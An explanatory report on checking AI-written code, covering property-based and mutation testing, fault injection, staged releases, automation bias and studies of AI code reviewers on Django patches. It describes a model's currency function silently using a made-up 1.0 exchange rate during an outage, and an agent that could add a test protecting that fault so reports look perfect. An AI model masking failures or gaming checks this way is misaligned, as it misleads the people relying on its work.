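An ordinary test checks the code's output for one input against one expected answer. In property-based testing, a developer instead states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For a function that sorts numbers, the rule might be that the output is in ascending order. When the tool finds a failure, it searches for the simplest input that still fails, which makes the fault easier to understand.

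One rule for the currency function is that doubling the amount should double the result, apart from rounding. The faulty version satisfies this rule, because it converts 10,000 yen to 10,000 dollars and 20,000 yen to 20,000 dollars. Testing a million amounts would not expose the fault, which depends on the state of the service and not on the amount. The developer also has to make that state a test input and specify that the function must either use a real rate or return no amount. The tool would then find a violation almost immediately, such as one yen converted to one dollar during an outage.

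*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) cites a comparison of property-based and ordinary tests in 40 Python projects. Researchers planted small faults in the code, and the tests caught 1,610 of them. Ordinary tests caught 1,365, and property-based tests caught 467, including 245 that the ordinary tests missed. There were far fewer property-based tests, but each was about 50 times as effective as an ordinary test. They caught 96 per cent of the 467 faults within 350 generated inputs.

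Writing good properties used to take a lot of skill, and models now do some of that work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, wrote property-based tests and reported 984 suspected bugs. In a reviewed sample, 56 per cent were valid and 32 per cent were valid and worth reporting. Computing cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug and $17 per bug worth reporting, not counting the time people spent sorting the reports.

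In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied the same agent, with newer models, to ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the machine learning library PyTorch. They filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs after the models' training data ended. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 (and fixed 23 of those) and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting a response. Most of the bugs were silent errors that produced wrong results rather than crashes, in software that experts have tested for years.

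The documentation stated the property being checked in 78 per cent of the tests. The method worked so well because it could rely on documentation, and this reliance is also its main limit for ordinary maintenance. A model can check PostgreSQL against its manual, but if a company has never written down what its software should do when an exchange rate is missing, the model has nothing to check the code against.

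A tool can also derive a property from the wrong source. *PROGRESS* (2026) compares properties based on a method's intended purpose with tests derived from its current code. The purpose-based properties could expose a fault that the code-based tests had missed because they treated the faulty behavior as correct. They also raised a modest number of false alarms, with 64 of 880 properties failing on code that the researchers had not altered.

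### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests instead of the program. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has detected the change. If every test still passes, the tests would also miss a real fault of that kind. *Teralizer* (2025) gives the example of a function that returns a number's absolute value by leaving the number unchanged if it is zero or more and flipping its sign otherwise. A test that tries only zero can't detect a change of the condition from "zero or more" to "exactly zero", although the changed function returns −5 for 5.

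In the currency function, the tool might replace the fallback rate of 1.0 with 2.0. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) lists constant replacement among the standard changes made by Cosmic Ray, an established Python tool. The existing test would still pass, because it never reaches the fallback line. The surviving mutant shows that no test checks what the program does in an outage.

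A coverage report would also show that the line never runs, and with less work. But if somebody added a test that cuts the connection and checks only that the function returns a number, coverage would be complete and the change to 2.0 would still pass.

A developer can't learn from the surviving mutant that 1.0 is wrong. An agent told to eliminate the mutant could add a test that expects 10,000 yen to become 10,000 dollars during an outage. That test would detect the change to 2.0, and the mutation report would look perfect, but the test would protect the fault. A person has to decide what should happen in an outage before anyone writes the missing test.

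Canedo found a subtler weakness in an air traffic control simulator. One test checks the width of the loop that an aircraft flies while it waits to land. A mutant lowered a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the loop 24 per cent narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6 per cent but still passed, because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own code at the same wrong speed. After Canedo took the expected value from published flight procedures instead, the test suite detected eight more of that module's 46 mutants. These results come from one system by one author, but the same mistake is easy to make wherever a test uses the program's own code to calculate the expected answer.

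Yu and colleagues' work on SWE-bench Verified gives some idea of how much additional tests can catch. Their first round of new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not run before raised this to 198, and adding tests based on wrong patches the model invented raised it to 251. The procedure cost $4.98 per task whose tests were improved. However, the researchers had the developers' correct fix for every task, which a maintainer working on a new request would not have.

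The main drawback of mutation testing for a team checking its own code is the computing time. Running a ten-minute test suite on each of the 366 mutants in Canedo's study, one after another, would take 61 hours, so teams usually limit the method to recently changed code. Agents can also do mutation testing informally. In the project Leith studied, Claude sometimes broke its own code on purpose, confirmed that a test failed and then restored the code.

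### Comparing the old and new versions

A team can run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and look for differences. The old version's outputs serve as the expected answers, so nobody has to write them. The method is particularly good for refactoring and for moving old code to a new language, where any difference is suspect.

For the currency function, the team could replay last month's invoices through both versions. Each needs the exchange rate recorded at the time, or changes in the rate would look like faults. The results can differ only on a day with an outage, and a month of invoices will probably not include one.

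If the replay does include an outage, the old version stops with an error and the new one returns 10,000 dollars for 10,000 yen. The comparison shows this difference, but the maintainer asked for the crash to be removed, so she expects the versions to differ. She will notice the problem only if the report shows the amount and she looks at it.

Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the patches they compared, and could reach a verdict on only 26 of 77 differences. The technique shows a reviewer where to look, which saves time on a large change. It can't establish whether the new behaviour is right, because in a bug fix the old version is wrong by definition.

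### Fault injection

In fault injection, a team causes a failure on purpose to see how the program responds. It might disconnect a server, delay a reply or return damaged data. The simplest version for the currency function makes the stand-in for the rate service refuse the connection, so every test run executes the fallback line without waiting for an outage.

The result of fault injection depends on what the team counts as success. Many such exercises test whether the program stays up. The faulty function passes because the model wrote it to survive this failure, and it would score better than the original version, which crashed. The test also has to check the accounts and require that no invoice enters them without a real rate. With that condition, fault injection is the most direct of the seven checks for this fault, and a developer can add it as one short test.

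Failures that need several causes at once, like Microsoft's outage in November 2026, are harder to find. If 20 things can go wrong in a system, there are 1,140 combinations of three to try.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first. The team watches for errors, widens the release step by step, and can return to the previous version if something goes wrong. Unlike the other checks, a staged release uses real data and conditions, so it can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. It also limits the damage from an obvious failure to a few users.

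Trying the new version on a small share of invoices does little to catch the error in the currency function. Suppose the company sends 5 per cent of its ten daily foreign invoices through the new version for a week, which is three or four invoices. If the service is down 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance that one of them meets an outage is about 0.35 per cent, so the team would almost certainly see no problem. Even during an outage, the error rate on the team's screens would fall, because the new version no longer crashes.

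An alert would help if it tracked the right thing, such as the number of invoices booked while the rate service was unavailable, but again, somebody has to have thought of that case. An alert can also come too late. The Windows defect behind Microsoft's outage ran worldwide for more than three months before it caused trouble, and by then the company could not quickly reverse the change.

Rollback also fixes only the code. Restoring the old currency function would stop new errors but leave the wrong amounts in the accounts. If the company stored the exchange rate and its source with every invoice, it could find and correct those amounts.

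## What human and AI reviewers catch

The seven checks on the currency function work only if somebody has thought about outages, and code review gives a second person the chance to do so. A colleague who reads `rate = 1.0` can ask whether the company wants to book invoices at a made-up rate, and may know that the accountants would rather wait a day.

Reviewers can notice when nobody has decided what the correct result should be, which a test cannot do because it needs an expected answer. They can therefore judge whether a change does what the people who asked for it wanted, including in cases those people forgot to mention.

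### Why AI-written changes are harder to judge

Experienced reviewers read more closely where they see signs that the author was unsure, such as a misleading name or a comment that contradicts the code below it. These signs are much less useful for reviewing a model's code, because a model writes tidy code with confident comments whether or not the code does what was requested.

Human reviewers also have more to read. At the company that ordered a doubling of pull requests, the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. A reviewer who doubts a line would normally ask the author what it was meant to do, but if an agent wrote the change, the person who submitted it may never have read that line.

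Reviewers say they are more cautious with AI pull requests than with human ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about both. About 65 per cent said they begin with less trust in AI pull requests. If doubts remained at the end of the review, 43.9 per cent would block an AI pull request, while 19.4 per cent would block a human one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review for 29.3 per cent when the author was AI and 14.6 per cent when the author was human.

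*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed how readily reviewers would accept a revision without requesting more explanation once it had passed the automated checks. The gap between human and AI revisions was widest for refactoring, where 146 respondents rated the AI revision lower and 21 rated it higher. The question about AI always came second, which may have exaggerated the difference.

Repository studies cited by Rahman and colleagues report that many agent-written pull requests receive no human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, reports that when people do review AI-written code, they go through more rounds of comments than they do for human-written code.

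### Automation bias

Automation bias covers only the additional faults a reviewer overlooks because a machine made the suggestion and she checked it less closely, not those she overlooks because they are hard to see.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied how people check such suggestions in a randomised experiment with 2,784 US crowdworkers. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure for a particular year and category, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's answers but had written them themselves to control the errors.

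The experiment varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected an answer. Half saw three wrong answers at the start, while the others saw three right ones. Half could win a bonus for accuracy.

People who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer answers. They overlooked more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68 against 66 per cent). Neither the bonus nor the run of wrong answers at the start made a meaningful difference. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than the enthusiasts did.

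Code review has a similar imbalance of effort. A reviewer can approve a pull request with one click, but to reject it she has to explain why and read it again later.

The results by type of error are the most relevant to software. Participants caught 82 per cent of misprints and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. Anyone can find a misprint by comparing two numbers on the screen, much as a developer checks a routine completion. Definition errors are more like errors in new logic, because the figure looks right to anyone who hasn't understood the rule.

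It is unclear how much of this is automation bias. Every participant saw suggestions, so there is no unaided group for comparing how often people would have made the same errors. Crowdworkers checking emissions tables also differ from maintainers checking code they will have to keep working on.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly professional developers. Only 25.0 per cent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8 per cent read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2 per cent skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one of the respondents had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

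As with the survey of incidents at large companies, a figure this high is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. A developer who accepts 500 suggestions, each with a 1 per cent chance of containing a hidden bug, has a 99.3 per cent chance of accepting at least one such bug.

Respondents who read code more carefully reported accepting fewer bugs (a rank correlation of −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). About one in ten of those with up to seven years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with about half of those with eight or more. These answers are self-reported and come from a small sample that Latif and colleagues recruited through professional networks and Facebook groups. Careful readers may also have reported fewer bugs because they work on easier code.

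### What people find when researchers plant faults

Researchers can measure how many faults reviewers miss by planting faults in a program and counting how many the reviewers find. Surveys can't show this, because reviewers don't know about the faults they miss.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a ChatGPT review, and some from a review that pointed out every planted issue and that the researchers attributed to an AI.

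The developers kept 89 per cent of the issues that ChatGPT raised and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. They reported more minor issues than developers working alone, but no more serious ones. Even the ideal review didn't save time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, so its comments would be better today, but reviewers may well still concentrate on the lines it mentions.

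That pull matters because developers like having the AI go first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) let ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar try an AI that offered a review up front and one that only answered questions. Most preferred the up-front review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where a reviewer is least able to notice what the AI left out.

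In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), two versions of ChatGPT, one specially trained for criticism, already caught many more planted bugs than paid contractors did. The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task but wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes lacked the necessary background knowledge. A maintainer who knows the program would presumably do better than the contractors.

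Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code revision. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the source was labeled as a human or an AI had no clear effect.

### Ninety patches and three AI reviewers

Many teams now have an AI review each change before it is merged into the main code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured how well this works on patches that look plausible but are wrong. Two of the three work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI to review every change.

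They took 90 patches that agents wrote for Django, a Python web framework, in response to real repair requests from SWE-bench Verified. All 90 passed the benchmark's own tests. After Shen's team corrected 11 of the labels from Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests, 55 patches were labelled wrong and 35 correct.

In early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, in descending order of price, each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. This produced 810 reviews. The reviewers had the request and the project's code, and they could run programs and write their own tests. They had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests used to assign the labels. They were instructed to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

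Every model accepted at least 45 per cent of the wrong patches at every effort setting. More effort helped all three models. Opus accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort, 26 at medium and 25 at high, so it barely improved from medium to high. Haiku kept improving, from 43 to 35 to 28. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses for Opus, but the results for the other two models are exploratory.

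In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong but decided that it didn't justify a rejection. Developers should therefore read the comments on accepted patches as well as the verdict.

### How many accepted patches are still wrong

A team needs to know what share of accepted patches are wrong. This depends on three numbers: the share of patches that are wrong when submitted (w), the share of wrong patches the reviewer accepts (s), and the share of correct patches the reviewer rejects (f).

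Accepted wrong patches make up ws of everything that arrives, and accepted correct patches make up (1 − w)(1 − f). The share of accepted patches that are wrong is therefore

ws / (ws + (1 − w)(1 − f))

Shen and colleagues found that the strengthened tests reject 16.7 per cent of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, so w, the share of passing patches that are wrong, is 0.167. Out of 1,000 such patches, 167 would be wrong and 833 correct. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of 55 wrong patches and 33 of 35 correct ones. At those rates, it would accept 79 of the 167 wrong patches and 785 of the 833 correct ones, so 9.1 per cent of the 864 accepted patches would be wrong.

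| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted, s (%) | Correct patches rejected, f (%) | Accepted patches that are wrong (%) | Cost per review (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Opus, low | 67 | 6 | 12.5 | 4.4 |
| Opus, medium | 47 | 6 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Opus, high | 45 | 6 | 8.8 | 12.0 |
| Sonnet, low | 65 | 6 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet, medium | 60 | 9 | 11.6 | 2.7 |
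| Sonnet, high | 49 | 9 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Haiku, low | 78 | 6 | 14.3 | 0.2 |
| Haiku, medium | 64 | 20 | 13.8 | 0.4 |
| Haiku, high | 51 | 11 | 10.3 | 0.8 |

The best reviewers roughly halve the share of wrong patches, which is good value for ten cents, but one in eleven accepted patches would still be wrong. The rejections also need checking. Opus at medium effort rejects 88 wrong patches and 48 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections are mistaken.

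The result depends heavily on w. If half of the arriving patches were wrong, a third of those that Opus accepted at medium effort would be wrong. When a team sends its reviewer worse code, a larger share of the accepted patches will be wrong, even if the reviewer is as good as before.

These numbers may also make the reviewers look worse than they are. After the experiment, a model classified the 55 wrong patches by whether the repair request required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It classified the behaviour as required for only 6 patches, not required for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test. If a request is for a longer grace period for books, and the strengthened test also checks journals, a reviewer can defensibly accept a patch that covers only books.

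If all 32 of these patches counted as correct, only about 70 of the 1,000 would be wrong before review. Opus at medium effort would accept 27 of those, or 3.2 per cent of the patches it accepted, but 93 of the 136 patches it rejected would be correct. A single model made these judgements and no person checked them, so the true share of wrong patches among those accepted is probably between 3 and 9 per cent.

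### Small programs with written requirements

Another experiment from November 2026 produced a very different result. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models from six companies review short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. The models accepted only 1.0 per cent of the buggy programs when they gave just a verdict, and 0.8 per cent when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. The proposed fix passed the tests in 93.1 per cent of the correct rejections.

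The richer review also raised the share of programs labelled correct that the models rejected, from 10.6 to 16.0 per cent. Many of these rejected programs were mislabelled. Farrag found inputs on which 79 programs that had passed an initial check gave wrong answers. With corrected labels, the share rose from 3.7 to 5.9 per cent.

Better models can't explain the gap between 1 per cent and 45 per cent or more, because Claude Haiku 5.5 was tested at high effort in both experiments. It accepted 51 per cent of the wrong Django patches, but at most about 6 per cent of the buggy programs in Farrag's experiment, even if it made all the mistakes recorded for the six models.

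The differences between the tasks matter more. One of Farrag's buggy programs was supposed to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Haiku worked through the program with 35 and 21 and found that it would repeat the same step forever. The requirement determines the right answer, and the whole program fits on a screen. A Django patch changes a few lines of a large framework, and the request often doesn't specify what should happen in unusual cases.

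The wrong Django patches had also passed a round of tests. Suppose an agent writes 100 faulty patches and the tests catch 80 of them. A reviewer who could spot 78 of those 80, and 10 of the 20 that passed, would find 88 per cent of the faults in a study without tests. In a project that runs the tests first, the same reviewer would see only the 20 that passed and find half of them. Farrag kept only buggy programs that failed their tests, so the reviewers faced the kind of fault that a good test suite would have caught.

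The Django figures give maintainers a better idea of what an AI reviewer adds after the tests have passed. Farrag's figures are closer to what it can do with a small function and a complete description.

### Whether author and reviewer share blind spots

If one model writes the code and another reviews it, both may misread the request in the same way, because they have probably learned from much of the same public code. A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the author adds little, even if it is accurate on average.

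The Django experiment gives some idea of how often two AI reviewers make the same mistakes. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They both accepted 21 of these patches, compared with about 13 if their mistakes had been unrelated. Requiring approval from both models would therefore lower the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 9.1 per cent with Opus alone to about 8 per cent. With unrelated mistakes it would have fallen to 5.5 per cent.

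This overlap doesn't prove that the models share a weakness. Some patches are hard for anyone to judge, and where the request didn't require the tested behaviour, both models may have been right. Both models also come from the same company, and a reviewer from a different company might overlap less.

Familiarity with the official fix seems to have made Opus's reviews worse. Given only the request, Opus could reproduce 67 per cent of the fix's changed lines that weren't in the request, which suggests that it had seen many of these fixes in training. Reviews that drew on this memory accepted 71 per cent of the wrong patches, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may approve a patch because the patch resembles the fix it remembers. This should be less of a problem in a company's private code, which the model is unlikely to have seen.

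Review by the same model is still better than none, since Sun and colleagues' agents found most of the flaws in their own insecure code when asked. Giving the reviewer the original request without the author's explanation probably also helps, though the evidence is indirect and comes from the earlier experiments on AI-written tests.

### Faster decisions in a million pull requests

Experiments with planted or known faults don't show how AI review changes a project's daily work. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It divided each project's history into three periods: before any AI reviewer, with language models that only commented on changes, and with agents that could also explore the project and run tools.

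Decisions on pull requests became faster in most projects. Where agents quickly took on a large share of reviews, the time from opening a pull request to a decision fell by 4.5 days per thousand changed lines, from 10.4. Where projects introduced AI gradually, this time fell by 2.5 days, from 8.5. Projects that had adopted language model reviewers early and heavily saw no significant change.

Dividing review time by the length of the change can make reviews look faster than they are. A two-day decision counts as four days per thousand lines for a 500-line change, but only two for a 1,000-line change. Reviews with agents tended to cover larger changes, but some of the gain must be real because the share of pull requests that waited more than two days also fell.

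Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, which they measured by six warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description. At least one sign appeared in 69 to 76 per cent of pull requests reviewed only by people, and in 78 to 94 per cent of those with AI involvement.

Most of that difference comes from a sign called "review buddies", meaning that one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that switches on an AI reviewer for every change will show this sign almost automatically. The study didn't count the faults that reviewers missed, so it can't show whether more or fewer reached users.

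Its description of how the work changed is more worrying. In 75 to 95 per cent of the reviews that agents started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote that he couldn't reproduce the bug but the change looked "very reasonable", and the project merged it. He may have read the code carefully, but there is no sign of that in the record.

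AI review doesn't always save time either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the automated comments, but the pull requests took longer to close on average.

### Working practices and their evidence

Keeping changes small has the most direct support. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more incorrect revisions in complex code, and Zhong and colleagues cite earlier research in which large changes received less useful feedback. An agent can easily split a large change, but linked changes should stay together so that a reviewer can see if one is missing.

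There is also fairly good evidence for writing down the intent before any code exists, although no experiment here tests it directly. Reviewers rarely missed a fault when the requirement was complete, and many of the disputes over the Django patches arose from something the request had left out. For the currency function, adding the sentence "If no rate is available, hold the invoice" would let a human or model reviewer see that `rate = 1.0` is wrong.

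The case for a named human owner rests on surveys. Reviewers say that unclear ownership makes them stop, and 93.1 per cent of Latif and colleagues' respondents agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. A name on a pull request helps only if the named person understands the change, which a reviewer can check by asking them why a particular line is there.

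The earlier cost rule implies that new logic needs closer review than routine completions, since most of the expected loss came from faults that nobody noticed. Beck and colleagues' participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so people don't seem to slow down on their own where they need to. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 300 lines, ten of which are new logic. At an even pace, she spends two minutes on those ten. If she spends three seconds on each routine line instead, she has about 45 minutes for the new logic. Finding the ten lines is difficult, though. The author or the agent could list every decision that the request didn't settle, but that list may be incomplete.

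Labels on AI-written code have the weakest support as a way to find faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers couldn't reliably recognise machine-written code without help. Developers there who knew the source did some kinds of checking more thoroughly, but in Singh and colleagues' larger experiment the label made no clear difference. Labels are also less informative when nearly every change has one, and a single label on a pull request doesn't show which parts a person wrote or corrected. They are more useful after a failure. If a team discovers that an agent replaced a missing exchange rate with 1.0, it can use the labels to find other changes by the same agent.

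Open-source projects have begun to write such rules down. According to Rahman and colleagues, these policies generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and answer for the result. Projects with a policy also see more disclosure and longer review discussions, although projects that care about review may be more likely to adopt a policy. Disclosure depends on contributors' honesty, because reviewers can't reliably tell whether AI wrote the code. The duty to answer for a change is easier to enforce, since a maintainer can refuse to merge anything its submitter can't explain.
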